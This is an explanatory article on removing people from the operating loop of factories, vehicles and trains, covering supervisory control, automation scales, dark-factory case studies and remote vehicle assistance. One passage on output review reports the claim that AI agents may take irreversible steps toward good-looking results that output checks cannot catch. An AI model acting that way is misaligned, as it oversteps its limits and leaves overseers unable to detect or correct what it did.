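# Lights-out and headless operation: removing humans from the operating loop of automated systems

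## Lights-out, headless and supervised operation defined

Lights-out operation means running production, or any other process, for a stated period with no people on site. The name comes from factories, where the owner can switch off the ceiling lamps because robots do not need them. Headless operation is a looser term for running a vehicle, an aircraft or a computer program with nobody at the wheel, in the cockpit or at a screen. Factory owners remove people to save labour and use the night hours, marine engineers do so to keep divers out of deep water, and some machines run without operators because they have to react faster than any person can.

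Lights-out and headless operation usually still involve people, who decide what the factory makes, get a message when a machine jams, and inspect the finished parts or read the log of a trip. These jobs differ from operating the machine and from one another. Someone who must approve each action can prevent an accident, while someone who reads the log the next day can only explain it. People often use a single phrase, such as "human oversight", for both roles.

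### The operating loop

Picture a room with an electric heater and no thermostat. The person in the room feels cold, decides to do something about it and turns the knob up. Twenty minutes later the room is stuffy and the same person turns the knob down. This repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is the operating loop, and the person whose inputs control the machine directly is the operator. (In law, "operator" can also mean the organisation that runs a service. An airline is an operator in this sense, although its pilots do the flying.)

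A thermostat can run this loop without a person. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heater on or off. The person still runs a slower loop around it, which involves choosing the temperature, noticing that the room has gone cold although the heater should be on, and unplugging the heater if something smells of burning. In most systems that people call autonomous, a machine likewise closes the fast loop and a person closes the slow one.

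The US National Research Council's report *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) splits the cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The scheme began as advice on air combat in the Vietnam era. Orienting, the least obvious step, covers everything that turns raw readings into a picture of the situation, such as merging data from several sensors or predicting where another aircraft will be in a minute. The cycle may run once, for a simple change of heading, or continuously. The report gives the example of a digital flight control system that runs 30 cycles a second, far more than a pilot could do by hand.

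### Lights-out and headless operation

"Lights-out" describes only the factory floor. Siemens' explanatory page *Lights-out factory* describes a dark factory as having no human intervention on site, while staff elsewhere oversee production and receive alerts when they need to step in. Siemens sells software for such plants and so has reason to make full automation sound close at hand, but it acknowledges that dark cells, meaning single groups of machines, are more common than whole dark factories. The method suits a standard product made on a fixed schedule and is harder to use for a product with many variants. Siemens calls the usual compromise "lights-sparse", meaning that only some areas or operations run without people.

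Any claim of lights-out operation needs a stated boundary and duration, because the term covers very different practices. A machine shop that loads its lathes at ten in the evening and unloads them at six has eight hours of lights-out production, while the Japanese robot maker FANUC is known for unattended runs of up to 30 days.

"Headless" comes from computing. A headless computer, like most servers in a data centre, has no screen, keyboard or mouse attached, and a headless program runs without showing a window. Writers also apply the word informally to vehicles and aircraft, but the usual terms, and the ones with official definitions, are "driverless", "uncrewed" and "unmanned".

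Global Hawk, an American surveillance aircraft, is perhaps the closest thing in aviation to a literally headless machine. According to the National Research Council, its first ground station, in 1998, had no stick or rudder pedals. Staff could give the aircraft a path to follow, but signals took too long to travel for anyone to fly it by hand. Take-off and landing, when someone might have needed to do so, were automatic.

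### Presence, control and intervention

Both terms run together three separate questions. Is anyone there? Does anyone control the motion? Could anyone step in before it is too late?

A remotely piloted aircraft has nobody on board, but an operator at a control station moves it much as an onboard pilot would. The US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of an unmanned aircraft, quoted by the National Research Council, requires only that no pilot be on board, so it covers both remotely piloted aircraft and aircraft that fly themselves. An aircraft can also have people on board but nobody at the controls. At a Paris air show in 1914, the makers of the Sperry autopilot flew an aeroplane past the crowd with both pilots standing on the wings.

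A person can be present and controlling a machine but still be unable to intervene in one of its automatic functions. For example, a driver sits in a car and steers it, but the airbag fires automatically, too quickly for the driver to cancel it. Engineers decided in advance the conditions under which it fires.

Official definitions differ on whether an autonomous aircraft can allow human intervention. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, reserved the term "autonomous aircraft" for an unmanned aircraft that "does not allow pilot intervention" in how the flight is run. The National Research Council committee called this unfortunate, because designers of unmanned aircraft let people intervene whenever they are in contact with the aircraft and have little apparent reason to forbid it. The committee preferred "does not require" to "does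 not allow", and it dropped the requirement that the aircraft be unmanned, since an aircraft could fly itself with passengers or crew on board. Under the committee's wording, a regulator can ask whether the aircraft is safe without constant watching and still want someone to be able to step in.

"In time" needs to be defined with a number. Suppose a remote supervisor takes five seconds to notice an alert, look at the camera picture and press a button. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres in those five seconds, so the supervisor can respond in time to road works blocking the lane 200 metres ahead, but not to a child who steps out 20 metres ahead.

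### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases deal with this last question. A human is in the loop when the system cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when no person can intervene in time to change the action. Each phrase applies to a particular action at a particular moment rather than to a whole system. In the car example, the remote supervisor is on the loop for the road works but out of the loop for the child.

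Actual usage is much less consistent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. The paper traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply responses on which developers train the next version. Someone who labels training pictures can therefore be "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense without ever seeing the system run or having a chance to stop it.

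Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that writers should use the "in the loop" metaphor far more sparingly. They point out that it mixes two ideas. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information without expecting you to act on it. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to motors, and somebody or something has to act at every stage. In their view, a program that recommends decisions about people has no such return path, because its information comes from many places and the decision does not normally go back to them. Calling a person "in the loop" of such a program may mean only that the person is kept informed. They call the use of the phrase as reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

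Their objection is strongest for the clerk who signs off on a program's recommendations. It is weaker for factories and vehicles, where there is a physical path from sensor to motor and back, and the person's place on it can be identified. Even there, the distinction between being informed and being able to act matters, because a control room can show operators what is happening without giving them a useful way to intervene.

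### What a supervisor does

Supervisory control means directing a machine by setting goals and limits and monitoring it, instead of working its controls. The idea owes most to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with an office. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes this as working "through the medium of a talented assistant", and concludes that monitoring becomes the person's main task, because one has to work out whether the assistant needs help before helping it.

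Supervised operation has a strict and a broad version. In the strict version, the computer closes the loop itself by sensing the results of its actions and correcting them. In the broad version, it may only translate, either by condensing many readings into a display or by turning one command into many small movements, without reacting to what happens next. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor may be unable to tell which version is running, because they see and act only through the computer. If a part slips while the computer is only playing out a sequence, nothing will correct the error until the supervisor notices it.

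Sheridan and Hennessy list five functions of a supervisor:

- Planning: deciding what the computer should control and when it should shut down.
- Instructing, or teaching: programming that plan into the computer.
- Monitoring: watching the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments to its settings.
- Intervening: breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
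- Learning: drawing on the experience to plan better next time.

Among these functions, monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner cycle. A slower cycle leads from intervening back to new instructions, and the slowest leads from learning back to planning.

An experimental robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s illustrates the list. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided it onto the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then set the force of the grip, recorded a half turn and added a test. In the test, the arm pulled back a little, and if it met resistance above a certain force, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, returned to the start and turned again. The arm could repeat this cycle by itself until the nut came free, while the operator watched. The operator then saved the sequence for other nuts if it worked,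 or edited it if it did not.

The operator could interrupt the automation by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. A takeover occurs when a person takes control from the automation. It was awkward even in this small case because the operator's control arm and the working arm might be in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before the operator could continue.

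Supervision can be far simpler than this. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example, a lift attendant sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. On a larger scale, one supervisor and one computer can direct many machines at once, which is a large part of the economic appeal. But a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and might be unable to weigh it all even with every reading available. The supervisor therefore depends on the system to select what to show, raise an alert when something needs attention and, ideally, suggest what to do and what the result would be.

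The reason given in 1984 for keeping a person in this role was that people coped far better than computers with non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the criteria for a good outcome in a situation nobody had foreseen. Computers have changed enormously since then, but specifying those criteria in advance is still difficult.

### Operating controls and supervising outputs

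In output review, a person checks a finished result or proposed decision before it takes effect. The reviewer is further from the controls than a supervisor, who can act while the machine is running. Unlike a machinist at a hand-operated lathe, an inspector who checks in the morning what an unattended lathe made overnight plays no part in running the machine.

The machinist sees the cutting edge, hears the tool start to chatter and feels the vibration through the handwheel, and so would know at once if the tool chipped. The inspector has only the finished parts, their measurements and perhaps a log. If the tool chips overnight, the inspector has to infer it from scratched parts, which is possible only if the damage left marks that the inspection can detect.

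The machinist and the inspector also differ in when they can act. The machinist has a second or so to ease off, and can save the part by changing the tool's next movement. The inspector has minutes or hours, but only after the cutting has finished. The inspector can pass or reject the part and have someone change the program for the following night, but cannot undo the cut. A remote supervisor watching the same lathe overnight would fall between the two, with a summary on a screen and the power to stop the machine or alter a setting.

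Operating and supervising also require different skills. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". The machinist relies largely on manual skill and hearing. The inspector needs to know which dimensions matter, how large a sample to measure and which faults can be hidden in a finished part. Neither job is an easier version of the other, and a good machinist may be a poor inspector. Someone who only supervises may also lose the ability to operate, which is central to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the ironies of automation.

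Reviewers are also at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it fails to flag. Some errors do not appear in the output at all. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is true of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. They say an agent may do something irreversible on the way to a result that looks good, and that checking outputs alone cannot reliably catch it. In a less serious case, the lathe may wear out a bearing overnight even though all the parts it makes measure correctly.

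### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale from manual to automatic operation has ten levels. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms.

At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects one, which the person may decline. At level 5 the computer carries out its selection if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces the selection early enough for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether it reports to the person afterwards. It always reports at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and at level 9 reports only when its program determines that it should. At level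 10 the program also determines whether to do the job at all.

The scale fits a single decision quite well. Level 5 puts a human in the loop, level 6 puts a human on the loop, and levels 7 to 10 leave the human out of the loop for that action. The scale works less well when people use it to grade an entire machine. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously others had taken the list.

A machine can do some parts of a task and not others, so a single number may not describe how automated the task is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A storm-warning system might gather and interpret radar data by itself but leave the pilot to choose a course. A crane might lower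 a load automatically after its driver has judged the scene and picked the spot by eye. Both might be rated in the middle of a single scale, although they can fail at different stages. The pilot may choose sensibly on the basis of false information, while the crane may lower the load badly even though its driver judged the scene correctly.

Monitoring and control can also be automated separately. Wilson and colleagues quote an early remark in the literature that the two kinds of automation are "quite independent of one another". In one car, the driver steers and a sensor sounds an alarm if the car drifts out of its lane. In another, the car steers and the driver watches for mistakes. A person and a machine share the work in both cars, but the person's task is completely different. A scale from manual to automatic would show only that the second car is more automated.

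A machine's position on the scale can also change from hour to hour. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish starting and stopping, normal running, dealing with faults, and standing idle for maintenance or repair, and observe that people and computers divide the work differently in each. In the nuclear plants of their day, an extreme abnormality triggered the emergency systems electronically, and the staff took the follow-up steps. The staff handled less threatening failures entirely themselves. A single number could not describe how automated such a plant was, because it was most automatic in extreme emergencies and much less so in lesser failures.

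Lastly, a single scale can misleadingly suggest that human involvement falls with each step towards automation. The National Research Council committee argued that the human role becomes more important towards the autonomous end, because someone has to ensure that the system is properly designed, tested and monitored. The claim is fair, but engineers and test staff do most of that work long before the flight. The pilot's job does not necessarily grow as a result, and a person monitoring a screen may still have little to do.

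### One delivery, made three ways

Suppose a parcel has to go from a depot to a house across town, and a parked van blocks the lane halfway there. The parcel could travel in an ordinary van with a driver, in a self-driving vehicle with a supervisor in a remote control room, or in a self-driving vehicle that nobody watches and whose trips an auditor reviews afterwards. The table lists Sheridan's five functions alongside the four stages of the driving itself.

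| Function | Driver on board | Remote supervisor | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Depot staff choose the address; the driver chooses the route | Depot staff choose the address; software chooses the route | Depot staff choose the address; software chooses the route |
| Teach | Nobody; the driver works the controls | Engineers set limits in advance; depot staff enter the trip | Engineers set limits in advance; depot staff enter the trip |
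| Acquire information | Driver | Vehicle's sensors | Vehicle's sensors |
| Analyse it | Driver | Software | Software |
| Choose | Driver | Software; the supervisor approves unusual manoeuvres | Software |
| Act | Driver | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Monitor | Driver | Software throughout; the supervisor at intervals and on alerts | Software only |
| Intervene | Driver | Supervisor if there is time; otherwise an automatic stop | Automatic stop only |
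| Learn | Driver and depot staff | Supervisor and engineers | Auditor and engineers |

A driver who comes up behind a parked van checks for oncoming traffic, pulls out and goes round it, probably without remembering it later. The questions of who is present, who controls the motion and who can intervene all have the same answer here, which is the driver.

Remote assistance is advice or permission sent to an automated vehicle that keeps control of its own steering and braking. For example, a vehicle stopped behind a van sends its remote supervisor a request to cross the centre line. The supervisor checks the camera pictures and gives permission, and the vehicle steers itself around the van. If the supervisor steered the vehicle from the desk instead, that would be remote driving, and the supervisor would be an operator while doing so. Remote driving needs a faster and more reliable link, because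 a pause in the signal that would only delay a permission could cause a remotely driven vehicle to hit the van.

On the ten-level scale, this vehicle is at level 5 while it waits for permission. If a cyclist swerves in front of it a moment later, it brakes without consulting anyone, which puts it at level 7 or above, nearer the automatic end of the scale. Averaging the two levels would not help the supervisor, who needs to know which situations will make the vehicle ask for permission.

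A vehicle that nobody watches has to deal with a van blocking its lane without help. If its engineers planned for blocked lanes, it may go round the van or take another street. Otherwise, it should at least reach a safe state, a condition such as stopped and powered down in which a system that is faulty or cannot handle its situation can do little harm. A vehicle that stops on a level crossing is not in a safe state. Safety therefore depends heavily on the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the engineers designed the system. The fewer people available to rescue a vehicle from situations its designers did not foresee, the more carefully someone has to choose where it may go.

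The auditor reads the log after the delivery has succeeded or failed, so the audit cannot change that trip. It is therefore not strictly output review, which takes place before a result has effect. The audit can only change later trips, and its value depends on how many trips happen before it takes place. If a fleet makes 500 deliveries a day and has one audit a week, a fault that affects one trip in a hundred would occur about 35 times before anyone read about it.

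## How a factory runs with no one on the floor

If a drill breaks at eleven at night in an unstaffed factory and the first shift arrives at six, the machine could spoil parts for seven hours before anyone finds out. Computer-controlled machines can easily cut metal by themselves, but leaving them alone overnight is harder because automated systems have to load them, check their work and stop them when something goes wrong.

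### One night in a machining cell

A machining cell is a group of computer-controlled machine tools with robots to load and unload them. FANUC cuts parts for its own products in such cells at a plant near Mount Tsukuba in Japan. According to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, the plant has 13 sets of cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. One of these cells might make gearbox housings from six in the evening until six in the morning.

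Before the staff go home, they write the cutting program and test it on a first part. They also fill the bins with rough castings, top up the cutting fluid and make sure the machines have enough sharp tools, including spares for any that wear out before morning. IMTS, a trade show whose exhibitors sell this kind of equipment, describes tool magazines that hold hundreds of cutters.

At Tsukuba the castings can lie in the bin in any order. A robot picks one up with an electromagnet or a vacuum gripper, depending on the material. At the machine, a robot locates the casting with a camera, adjusts its grip to the casting's size and sets it in a jig, which holds it still during cutting. A probe on the machine's spindle can then touch the casting at a few points to confirm that its position matches the one in the program.

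Cutting wears tools down, and an unattended cell has no machinist to hear when one is failing. Instead, software tracks how long each tool has been cutting and switches to a spare at a set limit, while a sensor checks the tip for breakage. Metal chips can also stop an overnight run if they pile up around the part. A Japanese machine-tool plant called DS3 automated the collection of chips and cutting oil as well as the loading, and Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) gives its longest unmanned run as 72 hours.

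After cutting, a large robot at Tsukuba holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges. The part is then cleaned and taken to a coordinate measuring machine, which compares its dimensions with the drawing. Driverless carts carry it between these steps. FANUC acknowledges that it is still working on automating visual inspection and the inspection of screws, so a scratch on a housing with the right dimensions might go undetected all night.

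Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. a camera fails to find a casting because oil is glinting on the surface. The Tsukuba cells repeat the step without stopping the line, and the camera may well find the casting on the second try. Half an hour later, a drill snaps inside a housing. Trying again would make matters worse, so the machine stops, the robot stops feeding it, and the software sends an alarm to a technician's phone. The technician can check the readings from home but cannot pull out the drill, so the machine stands idle until morning. The other machines in the cell keep running if they do not depend on it.

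At six, someone reads the alarm list, makes the cell safe to enter, removes the broken drill and decides whether to scrap the housing. They also check the parts machined just before the break, since the drill may have been cutting badly for a while. Staff then do the jobs that the cell could not, such as visual inspection, repairs and refilling the bins.

At the motor-parts plant where FANUC combined two older factories in June 2024, machines now also supply the cutting fluid and change the jaws that grip parts in a lathe, according to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. IMTS says that in some cells people need to step in only weekly or monthly, to change tools or replenish material.

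The operator's work moves away from the machine and towards the start of the job. Michigan Public (2011) described a mould shop where shaping a metal mould had once taken one machine and one operator. By 2011, one operator was programming several machines that carved steel almost continuously and largely unattended.

### A machine that stops itself

Stopping a machine when its drill breaks follows a rule much older than the industrial robot. Under this rule, which Toyota calls jidoka, a machine that detects something abnormal should stop itself so that it does not go on making defective goods. The idea goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, whose automatic loom stopped when a thread broke or ran out. Looms without this device kept weaving flawed cloth after a thread broke, so someone had to watch each one. Because Toyoda's loom stopped itself, one worker could look after several and go only to those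 that had stopped.

Jidoka has four steps. The machine or a worker detects an abnormality and stops the process. People then correct the immediate fault, look for its cause and change the process to prevent a recurrence. The Japanese word sounds like the ordinary term for automation, but one of its characters has an added element meaning "person". Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who wrote about Toyota's methods, thought that a factory could get 90% of the benefit of full automation this way. The last 10% would require machines that correct their own faults, which cost too much in his day.

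At Toyota somebody comes to a stopped machine straight away, but a machine that stops in an unattended factory at night stays idle until morning. If a machine that makes a housing every six minutes chips a tool at eleven at night and cannot detect the chip, it will make 70 bad housings by six in the morning. If it detects the chip and stops, it spoils one housing and leaves the rest of the castings uncut. Stopping is clearly better in that case, but a false alarm at eleven also loses seven hours of production, whereas in the daytime somebody could clear it in a minute or two. An unattended machine therefore needs a more accurate detector than an attended one, with fewer false alarms as well as fewer misses. Automatic retries help with false alarms, provided that engineers allow them only where a second attempt can do no harm.

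### The chance of an uninterrupted night

How reliable does a cell have to be? Call the average running time between stops that need a person *M*. Suppose that stops come at random, at the same rate all night. The chance that one cell runs for *t* hours without a stop is then exp(−*t*/*M*), where exp is the exponential function. If *n* cells stand in series, so that each part has to pass through all of them, a stop in any one halts the line. As long as the cells fail independently of one another, their chances multiply:

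chance of no stop = exp(−*nt*/*M*)

A line of ten cells, each of which stops once in 200 hours on average, runs for 120 cell-hours over a 12-hour night. Its chance of finishing the night without a stop is exp(−120/200), or 55%, so the staff would find it stopped almost every other morning. If each cell stopped only once in 2,000 hours, the chance would rise to 94%.

The same formula shows why FANUC pays so much attention to minor stoppages. If automatic retries clear nine out of ten of the stops that would otherwise need a person, *M* rises from 200 hours to 2,000, even though the machines go wrong just as often. A better recovery routine can therefore help the night shift as much as hardware that goes wrong one-tenth as often.

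Thirty days is a much harder target. The ten better cells would have less than a 3% chance of running for 720 hours without a stop. For even odds, each cell would have to run for over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, between stops. A claim that a plant runs unattended for a month is more believable if the cells work in parallel, each making its own parts, and the owner accepts that a few may have stopped by the end.

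Layout greatly affects how much output is lost overnight. With *M* at 200 hours and no repairs until morning, ten cells in series would lose about 25% of the night's output on average, because the first stop ends production for all of them. Ten identical cells in parallel would lose about 3%. This is partly why machining, where one machine can often do most of the work on a part, suits unattended running better than a long assembly line. Stores of half-finished parts between stations also help, since later stations can draw on them while an earlier one is down.

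Real stops are not quite random or independent. Tools wear, so a cell with fresh tools is likely to run more reliably than the formula predicts early in the night and less reliably towards morning. A power cut or a bad batch of castings can stop every cell at once. For a line in series, shared causes make the formula too pessimistic, because several stops that happen together interrupt the line only once. For cells in parallel, shared causes bring back the risk of losing the entire night's output.

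### What real plants leave to people

FANUC's reputation for 30-day runs rests on the claim that its robots build about 50 other robots a day, unsupervised. IMTS says FANUC has done this since 2001. But Bao Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, traces the 50-a-day figure to a CNN Money report on how the plant near Mount Fuji was running by 2003. Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, describes a FANUC plant in the same area where four workers per shift supervise robots that make robots.

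FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* makes the more modest claim that its machining plants can run unmanned for long hours, "including nights and weekends". In several of the assembly plants, people work beside collaborative robots, which are designed to share a space with them. The company also monitors temperature and humidity at Tsukuba, partly to prevent heatstroke, which suggests that people work there too. The 30-day run may well have happened, but it is a poor guide to how FANUC's factories generally work.

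Staffing figures for Philips' shaver factory at Drachten in the Netherlands also conflict. The factory has 128 robot arms, and many accounts give it a staff of nine, whom Tilley calls production workers and others call quality inspectors. Markoff (2012), reporting from the factory for the New York Times in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, counted several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China. The nine may be only the workers who do one kind of job. Markoff's figure is the better guide to how many people were in the building, so Drachten was highly automated but not a lights-out factory.

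Accounts of Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing differ even more. Bao Lam wrote that it runs "24/7 without any human presence". *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026), from the same news site, describes workers who load components into machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt, who toured the plant at the company's invitation, also describes people who clean camera lenses under a microscope and technicians who respond to alarms. Schmidt puts the degree of automation at 81%. Xiaomi's chief executive claims 100%, but only for "key processes", and the company can choose which processes those are.

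Schmidt's staffing figures are more useful than either percentage. A line with 220 employees makes 600 phones an hour, while a conventional factory with about 450 makes 300. Each phone therefore takes about three quarters less labour, but 220 people is still a lot for a "dark" line.

SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* corrects Xiaomi's slogan of one phone per second to one every 3.15 seconds, by spreading the stated capacity of 10 million phones over a full year. Eleven lines running nonstop at Schmidt's 600 phones an hour would make nearly 58 million a year, so either most of the lines are slower than the one Schmidt described, or they stand still for much of the year.

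Xiaomi's car factory, on a different site in Beijing, is sometimes confused with the phone plant. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports over 700 robots at the car factory, a car every 76 seconds and "few workers in sight", which is an impression rather than a headcount. No carmaker seems to have a dark plant yet. *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, repeats a forecast that the first will open by 2030. It says carmakers have not yet automated installing the wiring or fitting out the interior.

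*探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to a 'dark factory'"; Wu and Hong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a Shenyang Machine Tool workshop in north-eastern China late at night. Carts deliver parts to more than ten large machining centres, and hardly anyone is there. The company says "production efficiency" has risen by 50%, but does not specify whether this means output per worker-hour or per machine-hour.

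A second Xinhua report, *老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* ("An old machine-tool maker's 'lights-out' practice"; Zou, 2026), adds that a night inspector watches the machines' temperatures, the state of their spindles and the positions of the parts from a monitoring room at the side of the same workshop. Because someone is still on site, the workshop is not lights-out in the strict sense, even if its floor is empty.

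Like this plant with its inspector, many automated factories still need people. Zou reports that the plant has a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the real machines and predicts their behavior. In *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, Singh (2026) observes that many digital twins only display readings and cannot act on the equipment, so someone has to monitor them. Singh also finds that most efforts to predict breakdowns are still limited to pilot projects and narrow uses.

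The other plant in Wu and Hong's report belongs to Guanbaoshan Mining, part of the steelmaker Ansteel. Two large mills grind ore there, while robots inspect the equipment and sweep the floor. Staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away, so this is the purest case of remote supervisory control among these plants, but a weaker case of running unattended.

| Plant | What the machines do | Unattended running claimed | People who remain |
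|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, near Mount Fuji | Build robots | Up to 30 days, by 2003 | Four supervisors per shift, according to Tilley |
| FANUC, Tsukuba | Load, cut, deburr, measure and carry parts | Nights and weekends | Staff for work that is hard to automate |
| DS3, Japan | Load and cut parts, collect chips and oil | Up to 72 hours | Not specified |
| Philips, Drachten | Assemble shavers | None; runs all year with staff | Several dozen per shift, according to Markoff |
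| Xiaomi phones, Beijing | Assemble and test phones | Round the clock, though with staff | 220 per line, according to Schmidt |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Load, cut, clean and inspect parts | Round the clock | A night inspector beside the floor |
| Guanbaoshan, Ansteel | Grind ore, inspect and sweep | Round the clock is not claimed | Staff in a control centre 2 km away |

### Why some factories brought people back

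Product variants cause the difficulty Siemens mentions because each new one brings new ways for a part to arrive crooked or a gripper to miss. Singh adds that short production runs rarely pay for the engineering. *Lights out automation fact or fiction*, in the trade magazine Assembly, holds that the technology for lights-out product assembly often exists without a business case for using it.

General Motors invested heavily in robots in the 1980s to catch up with Japanese carmakers. People in the industry still tell a story that robots at its Hamtramck plant in Detroit painted one another instead of the cars. The story may be exaggerated, but most robots of the period only repeated stored movements and had little ability to sense whether the car was in the expected position.

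Tesla also cut back its automation, despite having better sensors. In 2012 Markoff had admired its California factory for flexible robots that could each do up to four jobs. For the Model 3, Tesla tried to automate much more of the assembly, and production fell far behind schedule. One robot struggled to pick up the fluffy fibreglass mats that went on top of the battery pack. In April 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake. The company removed a complex conveyor network and returned some of the work to people.

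A steel panel keeps its shape when a robot lifts it, so the robot can repeat the same movement each time. The mats, like the wiring that Vezess mentions, sag differently each time, and a person corrects for this by feel. Bran Ferren, a roboticist whom Markoff interviewed, made the same point about wiggling a radiator into place and slipping on a hose.

Adidas built two highly automated shoe factories, called Speedfactories, in Germany and near Atlanta. In 2019 it announced that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia. The company said it wanted to use capacity better and make a wider range of products, and it did not mention machine failures. The Speedfactories appear to have been able to make shoes, but not enough kinds of them cheaply enough.

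### Safety on an almost empty floor

Keeping workers off the floor prevents them from getting caught in machines. It also spares them heavy lifting and the mist of cutting fluid that FANUC says filled its older motor-parts factories. At Drachten, where people supervised the robot arms, the arms moved so fast that Philips enclosed them in glass cages to protect those people.

People still enter the robot's cage to clear jams, make repairs and set up new jobs. A robot that looks switched off may be waiting for a signal, and pulling out a jammed part can start it moving. The usual precaution is to cut the power and lock the switch before entering. A gate that cuts the power when it opens is a backup, although such interlocks can fail.

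*Analysis of the Impact of Human–Cobot Collaborative Manufacturing Implementation*, a study of people working with collaborative robots, reports that many accidents in robotic workplaces happen during non-routine work such as programming, maintenance, testing and set-up. *Virtual Reality Based Support System for Layout Planning and Programming* lists injuries in Sweden and Japan during repair and maintenance, along with unauthorised entry, sudden fast movements and robots that failed to stop.

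*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators, 355 of them in manufacturing. That is a few dozen a year on average, but the count does not separate accidents during maintenance from those during production.

Experience with the machine does not guarantee safety either. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a die-casting operator with 15 years in the trade who died in 1984 after being trapped between the back of a robot and a steel safety bar. The operator had received a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

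"Many accidents" is also a count, not a rate. Suppose a technician spends one hour a week inside the cage and 40 hours outside it, and half of the accidents happen in each place. An hour inside is then 40 times as dangerous as an hour outside. Lights-out operation removes only the hours outside, so injuries would fall by half, but the technician would be just as likely to be hurt during the hour inside.

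The number of visits depends on the same *M* that determines whether the line runs through the night. Ten cells that run all week and each stop once in 200 hours need a person about eight times a week. If each stops once in 2,000 hours, they need a person less than once a week. Fewer stops mean fewer injuries as well as more parts, as long as the factory does not respond to the drop in visits by sending people in alone. A technician clearing a jam at three in the morning may have nobody nearby to press the emergency stop.

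## How cars and trains run with no driver, and what remote staff do

An unattended machining cell that stops at midnight can wait for the morning shift, but a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it, including ambulances. The company that runs the car therefore needs someone on duty to help it move again. These remote staff usually work in an office hundreds of miles away and don't steer the car. Driverless trains need much less of this help, and cities have run them since the 1980s.

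### Cars that need a supervising driver and cars that do not

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The most important boundary here is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but a person at the wheel must monitor it continuously and be ready to take control at any moment, as Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo (2026), explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 also relied on a supervising driver.

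A Level 4 car does all the driving within its operational design domain. If something goes wrong there, it has to reach a safe state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", without anyone's help. Its passengers can sleep. (At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when the car gives a warning. Level 5 would be a Level 4 car with no limits on where it can go.)

The levels describe how a car and a person divide the work, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still Level 2, because it still needs someone to catch its next mistake. Product names are also a poor guide to a car's level. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" requires constant supervision. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla told the California commission its Robotaxi service relies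 on drivers in the car as well as remote operators.

### Why trains came first

Railways have their own scale, with five grades of automation:

- Grade 0: the driver runs the train by sight.
- Grade 1: the driver runs the train, and equipment brakes it if it passes a stop signal or goes too fast.
- Grade 2: the train drives itself from one station to the next, while a driver in the cab starts it, usually works the doors and handles emergencies.
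- Grade 3: nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board can work the doors and take over.
- Grade 4: the train runs with no staff on board.

London's Victoria line opened at Grade 2 in 1968. Unattended lines opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981 and in Lille, France, in 1983. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the general public in 2020.

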